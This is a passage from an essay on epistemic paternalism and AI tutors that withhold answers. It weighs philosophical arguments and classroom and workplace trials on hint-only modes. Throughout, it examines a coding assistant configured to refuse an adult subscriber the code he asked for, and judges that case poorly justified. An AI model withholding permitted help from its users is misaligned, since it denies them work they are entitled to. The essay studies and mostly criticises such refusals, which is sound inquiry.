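Most people see why others should use a checklist or get a second opinion, but are less likely to think they need one themselves. Ahlstrom-Vij starts his defence of epistemic paternalism from this difference. People are prone to bias and also overestimate how well they reason, so they tend to turn down help that would correct the bias. In one of Croce's examples, a health department requires clinicians to use statistical models for diagnosis because they might otherwise overrate their own skill. Making the models optional might achieve little, since the most overconfident clinicians would probably be the last to use them.

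A school could argue the same way about guided modes. A pupil who has read a worked solution may believe she could have found it herself. If she is wrong, she won't see a reason to turn on a mode that makes her try, so the pupils who would benefit most might be the least likely to choose it.

But school administrators and product managers can be overconfident too, for instance about their theories of learning. Even if a pupil needs help that she refuses, others may not know what help she needs. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore sets two conditions for interfering.

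### The alignment and burden-of-proof conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls the news media and the schools so completely that it can impose reliable scientific methods almost everywhere and remove misleading information. In a passage that Bullock quotes, he grants that this might do "epistemic wonders for the citizenry", but he thinks there could still be very strong reasons not to give a government that much control.

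Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that better beliefs can always be weighed against the loss of freedom, because it is often unclear how to compare such different goods. His alignment condition instead requires only that the non-epistemic reasons also favour the interference or are neutral about it. If a school has even one non-epistemic reason against locking the guided mode, the lock fails this condition, however much the pupils would learn.

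Under the burden-of-proof condition, the interferers must be able to show from the evidence a high likelihood that "everyone does or will benefit from the relevant form of interference", in the wording Croce quotes. They must also compare that benefit with what other options would achieve.

"Everyone" is a very demanding standard if taken literally. Suppose each pupil in a class of 30 has a 95% chance, independent of the others, of learning more with the lock than without it. The chance that all 30 learn more is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For a 90% chance that the lock helps all of them, each pupil's chance would have to be about 99.6%.

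Jackson (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology*, describes a version that is slightly easier to meet. It requires that at least one person end up epistemically better off and that nobody end up worse off. A pupil who already understands quadratics would then not count against the school's lock, provided it only wastes her time. A pupil who gives up in frustration, but would have learned something from an explanation, would still count against it.

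Whether the lock is justified also depends on the alternatives. A guided mode may easily work better than bare answers that pupils copy without reading. The school would also have to compare locking pupils into the guided mode with letting them leave it, and with giving them a full explanation followed by an equation to solve alone.

Ahlstrom-Vij had statistical evidence in mind because he was thinking of policies that affect many people. Croce proposes a broader condition, which requires strong reasons to believe that the people interfered with will benefit more than they would from the alternatives. A teacher who has marked a student's work for a year may have such reasons without any statistics, though a company that has never met the student probably needs statistics.

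The alignment condition is also stricter than it looks. Working out an answer usually takes longer than reading it, and a pupil who spends an extra twenty minutes on her homework loses twenty minutes of sleep or time with her friends. This lost time is a non-epistemic reason against almost any guided mode, though often a weak one. Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that a strong epistemic case can sometimes outweigh such a reason. He thinks these situations are not the norm, but they probably are for guided modes.

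### Epistemic autonomy and personal sovereignty

Critics of epistemic paternalism often say that it violates autonomy. On a common definition, an epistemically autonomous person believes only what she has found out for herself. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that this kind of autonomy has little or no value, so losing some of it is no serious objection to paternalism. Such a person couldn't even take her parents' word for her date of birth, so nobody could live this way, and it's hard to see why anyone would want to.

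He seems right about that kind of autonomy. His reply also counts against some defenders of withholding, because a company that wants adults to work everything out for themselves recommends the same odd ideal.

Bullock objects that he has overlooked a more important kind, personal sovereignty, which is a competent person's claim to decide matters that mainly concern herself, including how she inquires. Someone can get most of her beliefs from encyclopaedias, doctors and chatbots and still insist on deciding which of them to consult, and when. On the strictest view, nobody may ever override this claim for her own good, but Bullock's objection requires only that the claim have some weight. If it does, there is always a non-epistemic reason against overriding a competent adult, so no such interference can meet the alignment condition.

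Yet some of these interferences seem justified. In Bullock's example, Daphne is considering having a child and knows the chance of it having Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, may be as high as one in four. She agrees to a genetic test. By the time her doctor has the result, she is pregnant and has decided she doesn't want to know, because she intends to take responsibility for the child whatever happens. She prepares for the worst and grows more anxious. The doctor knows that she doesn't carry the trait, so none of her children will have the disease.

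Telling Daphne would override a decision about her own pregnancy, so the alignment condition forbids it. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm, so the doctor still has to weigh the reasons. Croce reaches the same conclusion about a bone-marrow donor who has asked to hear nothing about side effects. The donor's doctor knows that he is prone to hypochondria, so she tells him anyway that the operation went well.

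Daphne's case may be harder than it looks. If doctors break their silence whenever the news is good, patients who hear nothing will conclude that it is bad, and nobody will be able to choose ignorance. Even asking Daphne whether she would like some reassurance would tell her that the news is good. This is one more reason for the doctor to weigh, but it isn't enough to defend the alignment condition.

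Both doctors give good news to someone who didn't want any. The coding company withholds something its subscriber asked for and needs, so it has more to justify, even apart from his sovereignty.

### Bullock's dilemma

If interferers have to weigh the reasons, they need to know how much an epistemic improvement is worth. Bullock thinks defenders of epistemic paternalism can give two answers, and that both have problems.

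Defenders of epistemic paternalism can say that knowledge and understanding matter because they make people's lives go better. In that case, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism. It would be arbitrary to allow interference for the sake of knowledge but not for anything else that improves people's lives, just as it would be arbitrary to allow it only for dental health or good sleep.

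Ordinary paternalism must also sometimes favour ignorance. If exaggerating the dangers of drugs kept people off them and did them more good than harm, it would be justified on this view. So would deceiving a patient with a placebo that relieved his symptoms. Some patients develop a side effect because a doctor warned them about it, and an inflated self-image may help prevent depression. A pupil who is close to giving up mathematics might do better if her chatbot told her that she had nearly solved an equation when she hadn't. A school that cares only about her wellbeing can't reject this lie merely because it's false. It would have to show that the lie harms her in the long run, which it may well do.

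This is a bigger problem for philosophers who want epistemic paternalism to be a distinct doctrine than for the school, which can readily admit to ordinary paternalism. But the school then has to consider everything that affects the pupil's life, including her sleep, her confidence and whether she comes to hate algebra.

The other answer is that knowledge and understanding are valuable in themselves. Bullock imagines that someone plays you lectures on quantum mechanics while you sleep, with good reason to think you will absorb them. You have no interest in the subject, and the facts make no difference to your wellbeing. It seems that you would be right to complain, and Bullock thinks this holds even if you had wanted to learn quantum mechanics. If learning quantum mechanics can't outweigh your sovereignty, it is hard to see how understanding one function for fading skid marks could outweigh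 the subscriber's.

Ahlstrom-Vij can reply to the first version of this case that the uninterested sleeper gains nothing from the lectures. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, notes that both Ahlstrom-Vij and Goldman think a true belief benefits someone only if she is interested in the question. Simpson's example is the attendance at an Australian football match in 1998, which was 60,817. Learning this doesn't benefit readers who have no interest in the sport.

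That doesn't help with the sleeper who wanted to learn. It also makes the coding company's interference harder to justify, because the subscriber may have no interest in how skid marks fade. The company could say that he would be interested if he were better informed and reflected on it, since Ahlstrom-Vij counts such interests too. But the company would be guessing about a stranger and his racing game, whereas a school can be fairly confident in saying this about its students and algebra.

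The lectures are wrong partly because they are secret and the listener is unconscious. A guided mode that is disclosed to a pupil who is awake is less intrusive, so a smaller benefit might justify it. Bullock doesn't consider this side of the dilemma devastating, but she wants defenders to explain why epistemic value matters enough to justify interference. Pritchard's argument about understanding is a start, though it does little to justify any single refusal to answer.

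Croce replies to Bullock with a different idea of autonomy, taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Autonomy in this sense is a condition that people have in degrees, and it includes the ability to choose rationally and virtues such as good judgement and self-reliance. On this view, interfering with someone can violate her sovereignty but leave her more autonomous.

In Croce's example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes that the CIA was involved in 9/11 and the Kennedy assassination, and nobody hears evidence to the contrary. After moving to the city, she asks her friend Mary not to talk about the government. Mary invites her to dinner, shows her the counterevidence and explains how such communities sustain their beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is justified even if the discovery makes Sarah's life worse overall, because Sarah can now choose freely how to live. He doesn't think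 the lectures to the sleeper are justified, because they do nothing for the sleeper's autonomy.

Mary's behaviour does seem acceptable, but many people would call it arguing with a friend, since Sarah can change the subject or go home, and Mary gives her more evidence without hiding any. Her case doesn't show that a company may withhold something a user asked for. Croce's standard could also justify too much, because almost any skill makes a person slightly more self-reliant. The coding company, for example, could argue that a subscriber who learns to program will depend less on its product. But a competent adult can decide what to depend on, and she doesn't lose her autonomy by hiring a plumber instead of learning plumbing.

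### What the interferer doesn't know

Suppose you overhear someone in a library say that she wants to read about the Vietnam War, and you hide the one unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. Simpson points out that this may not be a favour, because her interests may change as she reads. She might become curious about war photography or the battles her father fought in, and the unreliable book might have been a good introduction to that. You could have found this out by asking her, but then you would have been helping with her inquiry instead of interfering with it.

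People also have to divide their effort between finding new information and thinking about what they already know, a point Simpson takes from the philosopher Jane Friedman. Someone who only reads new things may forget what she learned last month, but if she only reviews her notes, she misses whatever isn't in them. The best balance often depends on her temperament and state of mind. A chess coach knows more than his student about openings and endgames, and he may sensibly suggest puzzles on a day when she can't take in new theory, but she may know better than he does whether she can take it in that day.

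A chatbot that withholds an answer pushes the user to think instead of taking in new information. Sometimes this is what she needs. But a pupil who has been stuck for half an hour may have done all the useful thinking she can, and one with a history essay due tomorrow might want to save her energy for the essay.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people often can't judge at the time what is in their interests. Many adults look back on lessons that bored them and see that the material was worth learning. Simpson asks how many others still find it as pointless as they did at school, and whether lessons that follow pupils' interests leave more people grateful. He also points out that even if everyone should take an interest in a subject, such as Covid-19, this doesn't settle how much time they should spend on it. For example, a pupil may have to learn quadratics this year but not have to spend this evening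 on them.

In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi worries that interferers know too little about other subjects, whereas Simpson worries that they know too little about the person. Simpson thinks interference is clearly justified in jury trials, where the question is fixed in advance. Elsewhere, he thinks asking people usually works better, unless asking would completely derail their learning. Much of the disagreement is about how often asking would undermine the help. Simpson considers such cases unusual, but Ahlstrom-Vij's argument about overconfidence suggests that they are common, because people who overrate themselves will say that they don't need help.

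To consult a pupil, a chatbot in guided mode would have to ask whether she wants a hint, an explanation or the answer, and then act on her reply. Questions such as "Which two numbers multiply to 6?" are about the equation, so a company couldn't cite them as evidence that the mode consults users. Consulting the pupil would meet most of Simpson's objection, and the mode would no longer be paternalistic.

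Jackson adds that an interferer may wrongly assume that the evidence supports only one conclusion. A judge might withhold evidence because she expects the jurors to misread it, when their reading would be as reasonable as hers. They might even have thought of a suspect who had never occurred to her. Some philosophers deny that the same evidence can support different reasonable conclusions. If it can, Jackson thinks nobody should interfere just to replace one reasonable conclusion with another, although it may be justified to steer people away from an unreasonable one. Reasonable people can often disagree about a history essay or the design of a program, though not about the roots of a quadratic. A coding assistant might hide one way of storing skid marks to keep the subscriber from overrating it, when he may have had good reasons to prefer that method.

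### Who is fit to interfere

Goldman thought that people who interfere for someone else's epistemic good must be experts, but Croce disagrees. The professor who blurts out the solution to Hilbert's third problem is a leading mathematician, but she interferes badly because she pays no attention to what her student needs.

An interferer can also do well without special expertise. Emma and Frank, two experienced recruiters, have to choose 40 candidates from 200 CVs. Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women, so she gives him anonymized CVs without consulting him. She doesn't need to know more about recruitment than he does, because she only needs to have noticed his bias.

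Croce sets three requirements for an interferer. She must be in a better position than the other person on the matter, even if only because she lacks a bias that he has. Her judgement must come from competence, not luck, so a doctor who reassures a patient after reading someone else's test results isn't justified, even if the patient's own results happen to be the same. She must also be good at seeing what the other person needs, what he can use, and when interfering would do too much harm. For example, Emma shouldn't use the blind CVs if Frank is so suspicious of his colleagues that doing so would destroy his trust in her.

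By this standard, a model's skill at algebra or programming doesn't entitle a company to make it withhold answers. Croce thinks institutions can justifiably interfere if the people who design their procedures have the right virtues and the procedures reflect those virtues, though he expects this to be harder when many people are affected. The designers of a guided mode would therefore need to make it detect when a particular pupil has had enough hints. Letting her teacher, who knows her work, turn off the restriction would also help.

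### Power that nobody is using

A company that has never withheld an answer could still start doing so, and Harris argues in *Epistemic Domination* that this kind of power can matter even when nobody uses it. Epistemic domination is the capacity to control the evidence available to someone who has no similar control in return. Parents have it over young children because they choose their schools and books and tell them much of what they hear. A couple who rely equally on each other for information don't dominate each other, and each has a reason to cooperate. Harris compares his idea to one in political philosophy, that you aren't free while others have the power to interfere with you, "even if they happen to like you" and leave you alone.

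Harris doesn't think domination is always bad. Some of it is unavoidable, and well-informed people with good intentions can use it to help others. But people may begin to distrust their evidence simply because they realise that someone else controls it. A pupil who knows that her school can change a chatbot's answers might begin to distrust them even if the school never changes any.

Domination comes in degrees, and it usually shrinks when someone else gains some control. A teacher, for instance, makes parents' control over a child less complete. Harris restated this idea in *On Epistemic Domination*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He added that parents' control typically decreases as their children grow up, and that a wide choice of media greatly reduces the power of any one media figure.

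Rival AI tools should reduce a company's power in the same way. If the coding assistant refuses, the subscriber can paste his request into another one and lose only a few minutes. But switching helps only if the other tools behave differently, so it would have helped very little if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all made their guided modes compulsory. The user also has to know that the tool has withheld something, as he does after an open refusal. Other chatbots may be blocked on a pupil's school laptop, and a subscriber with months of work in one tool can't easily move to another.

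Rivals can cause a problem that Harris calls disorientation, in which people who get conflicting evidence from sources with different aims no longer know whom to trust. The pupil can settle the conflict by putting 2 into x² − 5x + 6 and getting 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, and the subscriber can run the code. Someone who asks two chatbots about a medical treatment usually has no such test, so a second opinion may leave her more confused.

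An override also protects users less than it seems to if the company can remove it whenever it likes.

### Pupils, subscribers and people in between

The school has a reasonable case for interfering with the pupil. Adults already require her to study mathematics, which few people think wrongs her, and a guided mode for her algebra homework adds only a little to that requirement. At 15, she probably can't judge how much algebra she will need later. Her teacher can get to know her and correct mistakes. The school's authority over her should shrink as she gets older, so a lock that is acceptable at 15 may not be at 18.

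This case covers only the subjects the school teaches, not a pupil's questions about her health or the news, where the school has less claim to decide how she inquires. Even for algebra, the school needs evidence that the lock helps, and it should ask pupils what they find useful. Simpson's argument applies to children as well as adults.

The company has a much weaker case. The subscriber is a competent adult, the game is his own, and he has said what he wants. The company has good non-epistemic reasons to give him the code, including that he paid. It doesn't know whether he cares how the code works or could have written it himself. It could also give him the code and offer a lesson with it, so it would have to show that refusing does him more good.

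University students are harder to place. A student on a programming course is an adult who has chosen to become a programmer, but she may not know which exercises will help her become one, and her lecturer often knows better. Bullock mentions in a note that epistemic paternalism might be justified only when it fits the person's own informed or rational aims. This condition would rule out the lectures to the uninterested sleeper, and probably the refusal to the subscriber, but allow a good deal of university teaching. Yet the same student may use the same assistant at the weekend to build a friend's website, and then she is in the subscriber's position. If she enrolled only because her parents insisted, it is less clear that becoming a programmer is her own aim.

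Suppose a bank sets its coding assistant to give a trainee programmer only hints for her first six months. She took the job partly to learn, but she also has work to finish, and her manager may judge her by how much she gets done. If a mistake in her code could lose customers' money, the bank has a good reason to make sure she understands what she writes, but that reason is to protect customers, not to benefit her. It might justify giving her only hints when she works on the payment system, but not when she works on the canteen menu.

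## Whether withholding answers improves learning

A school that locks its pupils into a guided mode for their own good assumes that withholding answers helps them learn, and an experiment could test this. Suppose the school randomly divides pupils into three groups for a unit on quadratics. One group practises with a chatbot that withholds answers, another uses the same chatbot with instructions to answer and explain, and the third has no AI. Two weeks later, all the pupils take a test without AI.

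If the two chatbots ran on different models, or if only one had a teacher's notes, a difference in marks might have nothing to do with withholding. Without the group that has no AI, we couldn't tell whether withholding helped pupils or only avoided some harm that the other chatbot caused. Marks on the practice problems wouldn't show how much pupils had learned, because they partly reflect the chatbot's help.

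*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes almost exactly this trial as future work. Its researchers also want to measure how much friction students tolerate before they abandon the tool. They found that a better prompt was not enough to make a tutor withhold answers under pressure, so anyone who runs such a trial should check in the conversations whether the guided chatbot withheld them.

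Trials so far have some of these parts. They mostly report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely marks are spread. On a test with an SD of 15 marks, an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 marks.

### Hints and answers in Turkish schools

The best-known trial, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, comes closest to testing whether withholding answers improves learning. It involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a plain chat interface similar to ChatGPT with GPT-4. A second group used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and included input from teachers. The third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

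During practice, the GPT Base group solved 48% more problems correctly than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later test without AI, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group that had practised without AI, and the GPT Base group scored 17% lower.

The hints removed a loss in exam performance but didn't produce a gain over having no AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading more into the result. Removing the loss is worthwhile for a school whose pupils will use chatbots anyway, but the exam results don't give other schools a reason to introduce them.

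A teacher who saw only the practice scores would also have thought GPT Tutor very successful. Students using it answered more practice problems correctly, but this did not raise their test marks. Perhaps the hints left them too little to work out for themselves, as in the guided exchange about the roots.

We also don't know how much of the difference between the two chatbots came from withholding answers. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students in the GPT Base group just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Students copied the mistakes. GPT Tutor had teachers' input, so its help may have been more accurate, and the trial can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of not giving wrong ones.

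GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That could change the result in either direction. Pupils can learn more from a correct explanation than from a faulty one, but they have less reason to question answers that are always right.

### When unrestricted access does better

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested another way of holding back help, which was delaying it. In their study, 334 university students studied for an exam, with rewards for performance. Some had only a textbook, some also had an AI tutor from the start, and others got the tutor only after some reading on their own. According to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the wait was ten minutes and the tutor ran on GPT-4.

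This trial compared students who had unrestricted access to an AI tutor, students who had to wait to use the same tutor, and students who had only the textbook. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD over the textbook alone, but making students wait lowered their scores by 0.21 SD relative to unrestricted access. If the two AI groups were equally large and 0.23 SD is their average gain, unrestricted access added about 0.33 SD and delayed access only about 0.12 SD.

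The students were reading about a new subject, though, and the delay kept them from someone who could explain it. Fischer and colleagues' finding is a reason not to make people wait for an explanation. It is less relevant to homework answers, because a pupil who asks for the roots of an equation may want to copy them.

Plain ChatGPT can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI and half forbade it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students in the AI labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this result is less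 certain. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

These students were adults at a selective college. Most used the full 35 minutes although they could finish early, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about pupils who use AI to finish their homework quickly. More than half of those in the AI labs had ChatGPT explain something, while 29% had it draft text. A few students used ChatGPT only to do the work for them. Their first essays were much better than those of the students without AI, but a week later, when they wrote on their own, they had no advantage. This fits the worry about copying, although there were only about seven of them.

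Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much they thought AI affected their scores on the later test. Those who had been allowed to use it predicted a gain of 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9, while those who had been forbidden to use it predicted 25.5. People who haven't tried a tool may badly overrate it, as Ahlstrom-Vij would expect, but the students who had been allowed to use AI were about right on average, which makes it harder to argue that they can't judge for themselves.

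### Steering people without refusing them

Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments in which researchers randomly chose which learners to steer towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Steering raised later test scores in four of them. One was the Turkish trial, where hints raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations (SD) compared with plain GPT-4. In the other three, a structured sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78 SD, written guidance by 0.22 SD, and a requirement to take notes by 0.13 to 0.14 SD.

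Not all four experiments are evidence for withholding, because a chatbot can answer every question while a student takes notes or follows instructions on how to use it. Scores did not improve in the remaining two experiments. One compared a scaffolded tutor with ordinary ChatGPT, and students learned about as much from either. That comparison is more relevant to guided modes than the note-taking experiment is. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

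The effects come from different ages, subjects and tests, so it would be unwise to use them to rank the methods. Still, notes and guidance seem to be serious alternatives to withholding. The burden-of-proof condition requires a comparison with other options, so a school that could get a similar benefit by asking pupils to write down each step has a weaker case for locking answers.

Other studies compare people who chose different ways of using the same tool. In one, participants who asked for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. But the people who chose hints were probably keener to learn, and may have done better with any tool. The result therefore doesn't show that people who want answers would learn more if they were given hints instead.

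Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found something similar among Chinese secondary students, according to Contractor and Reyes. AI lowered exam scores overall, with the loss concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as them. If time is what matters, withholding may work mainly by slowing pupils down. A teacher can also do that by asking for a written explanation of each answer. (The fastest finishers may differ in other ways, such as caring less about the exam.)

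### Guided tutors in ordinary use

Khan Academy, an American non-profit, designed its AI tutor Khanmigo to coach students without giving answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied it for two years in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose which grades would practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software, without an AI tutor.

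Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The estimate for a full year of active participation is 0.14 SD. These gains are useful for roughly $15 per student per year, but earlier research suggests that Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the achievement results can be explained without the AI tutor.

Students made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Almost all tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were one- or two-word replies to Khanmigo's questions.

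Students might have talked to Khanmigo more if it had sometimes given answers, or they might have just copied them. The trial had no version that gave answers, so its results don't show which is more likely. Schools can't assume that students who don't get an answer will use the hints, and those who close the chatbot and guess may learn very little from it.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues worked in the same Tennessee district and varied whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Students with AI help did better on the next question. On a short test a week later, the gains were small and uncertain, and the best were on material students had already practised.

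A British trial of Google's LearnLM had more encouraging results. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, 165 students aged 13 to 15 got help from LearnLM under a human's supervision, from a human tutor, or from fixed hints written in advance. Students helped by LearnLM then succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for those helped by a human tutor and 56% for those given fixed hints. A good conversation may help more than a prewritten hint, but no group could simply get the answer, so the trial did not test whether withholding it improves learning.

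*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) claims a benefit in its title, but the trial tested some tools that withhold answers and others that don't. One tutor withheld the final answers to practice problems, and another tool helped students debug Python programs without writing code that counted towards their grade. Other instructors built tools that explained homework questions or revealed worked answers on request. Instructors therefore can't tell from the overall benefit which kind to build.

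*StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor raised practice scores for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, as much as an hour with a human tutor did. This shows that AI can teach, but not that it teaches better by withholding answers. According to the Hechinger Report, an American education news site, AI tutors that don't give away answers haven't consistently beaten learning without AI.

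Researchers at the University of Cambridge measured how guided help feels to students. They gave 149 sixth-formers in England, aged 16 to 18, mathematics problems deliberately set above A-level standard. Students had a human tutor, the AI tutor Khanmigo Lite, or a search engine without AI features. Both the human and AI tutors were supposed to guide students without giving them the answers.

News Anyway reports that after two 20-minute rounds, the students using Khanmigo said they had pushed themselves significantly harder than the students with human tutors did. The students with human tutors attempted the most questions and found the work got easier. Afterwards, 5.8% of the human-tutor group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the Khanmigo group and 32% of the group using web search.

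The experiment took one session, so it couldn't show what students remembered weeks later, and no student used a chatbot that gave answers. Some effort may be necessary for learning, but effort alone doesn't show that a student has learned. The finding about stress may be the most useful one for the pupil's school. Megan Ennion, who led the study, thinks a chatbot is worse than a teacher at noticing how a student is responding to a challenge. A pupil who can't turn off the guided mode depends on someone noticing how they are responding.

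### Lower grades in Maryland

The most alarming recent result comes from an AI tutor that may have withheld answers in some courses but not in others. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The tutor answered questions using each instructor's course materials. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and the researchers randomly chose which instructors would add the tutor to their courses.

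Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, or 4.12 points out of 100 according to *AI la facultate*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech. It also lowered participation on the university's course platform, such as posting in discussions and taking quizzes, by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, the grade loss was 2.88 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

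Instructors could choose between a "direct instruction" mode and a "tutoring" mode, so the headline figures describe access to a configurable tool and are not evidence for or against withholding answers. Most student requests (73.8%) were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Liu said in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that quick answers may bypass the "productive struggle" students need.

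That may be true, but it can hardly explain the grades, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. For them alone to account for the average loss of 0.37 SD, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.146), enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who never used the assistant.

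Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the researchers, suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so prompted students to use other chatbots. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences between the instructors may also have affected the results. Final grades don't measure only unaided work, since they can include coursework.

In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) compares this trial with another study that Liu released the same month. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a practice site where an AI tutor gives step-by-step help through text, speech and a virtual whiteboard. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher in mathematics at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all.

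As Barshay points out, the study can't show that Goblins caused the higher scores, because keen students may both practise more and score higher. It also didn't compare Goblins with a version that gave answers outright. The difference between the two studies' results may be due more to what teachers did. In Arizona they assigned the problems, and half the students reached two a week, whereas in Maryland most students ignored a tool that was merely available.

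### Programmers and other adults at work

Trials with programmers are closer to the subscriber's case. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Contractor and Reyes report that the developers in that study who used AI scored substantially worse on a later unaided test. *(Im)Paired Programming* likewise states in its subtitle that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

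The company behind the coding assistant could quote both works to the subscriber. He might reply that he already knew he would learn less by not writing the code, and that he had paid for exactly that. The works also don't show that he would have learned more from a refusal. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked the assistant to explain the code it had generated did better than those who delegated the work or kept asking it to fix their errors. The programmers who asked for explanations had the code too. (They also chose to ask, so they may have been more curious to begin with.)

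Adults sometimes learn from work that AI does for them. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but did not improve that of junior ones. This fits Boyd's view that people who know a subject well can understand something new just by being told it.

### Too much help and too little

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software for school mathematics, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give a learner. A learner who gets too much help doesn't have to think, while one who gets too little wastes time, repeats her mistakes or gives up. The right amount depends on what she already knows and what she is trying to learn.

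Research on worked examples suggests that beginners learn better with more help. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper had students learn algebra either by studying solved problems or by solving the problems themselves. Those who studied solutions were generally quicker at similar problems afterwards and made fewer mistakes. A common explanation is that a beginner searching for an answer has little attention left to notice the method. Later researchers found that this advantage shrinks as people become more skilled, and that experienced learners can do better by solving problems than by reading solutions.

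On this evidence, a pupil who has never factorised anything should see x² − 5x + 6 = 0 solved in full, with reasons. After a few examples, she should get a solution with the last step missing, and then equations to solve alone. A guided mode that never shows a complete solution is worst for beginners, who most need to see one.

Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure" seems to support withholding answers at first. He had students attempt a difficult problem before anyone taught them how to solve it. They usually failed, but after the lesson they often understood the underlying idea better than students who had the lesson first. Trying the problem first may have helped them notice what they didn't know and given them something to compare with the right solution.

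In these experiments, though, a teacher then explained the solution, often by working through the students' own attempts. Productive failure also mainly helps students understand an idea and apply it to new cases, and does less to help them carry out a procedure quickly. The findings therefore support delaying an explanation for a while, as long as it is eventually given. They don't support a chatbot that keeps replying with questions, or a coding assistant that refuses to help the subscriber.

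### Is the evidence strong enough?

Almost none of the main trials has every part of the comparison that would isolate withholding:

| Trial | Same tool with and without withholding? | Group without AI? | Unaided test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly: the hint version also had teachers' input | Yes | Yes |
| Fischer and colleagues | Yes, as a ten-minute delay | Yes | Exam after the study period |
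| Contractor and Reyes | No: nothing withheld | Yes | Yes, at once and a week later |
| Oreopoulos and Low | No: the tutor always withheld | Yes | School district's tests |
| Liu and colleagues | No: instructors chose the mode | Yes | Final grades |
| Goblins study | No | Compared heavier with lighter or no use | End-of-year test |
| Cambridge study | No: both tutors withheld | Yes, with web search | No |
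| Shen and Tamkin | No: nothing withheld | Yes | Yes |

The case for withholding answers is strongest for school pupils who practise routine mathematics, would otherwise copy from an unrestricted chatbot, and will later sit an exam unaided. The Turkish trial supports withholding for these pupils, and the findings about copying and hasty homework make a benefit more plausible. This is some evidence that withholding answers is better than giving bare ones, but it isn't strong, because it relies on one trial with an obsolete model that was often wrong.

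Ahlstrom-Vij's condition also requires a high likelihood that *everyone* benefits, which an average can't show. If marks follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.18 SD means that a random pupil from the hint group would outscore a random pupil from the GPT Base group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if withholding made no difference. Some pupils could easily have learned less from hints than they would have from answers, and nobody could identify them from the average. Jackson's milder condition, that nobody ends up worse off, is no easier to establish from these results.

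The school hasn't met the condition if the alternative is a full explanation followed by an unaided problem. Research on worked examples favours that alternative for beginners, and the trial by Fischer and colleagues favours immediate access for older students reading about an unfamiliar subject. A school that still wants the lock could let half its classes use a chatbot that explains, then compare the two halves on a test a few weeks later. Without such a test, the school is making a reasonable guess about what is good for the pupil, and that guess is more likely to be right for her tenth quadratic than for her first.

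The company has even less evidence to support withholding answers. Delegating to AI can leave a programmer knowing less about a library he was trying to learn, but none of these trials compared refusing to write code with writing it and explaining it. If the subscriber isn't trying to learn, a test of what he can do without the assistant measures something he didn't ask for.

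## Choosing between delay, hints and refusal

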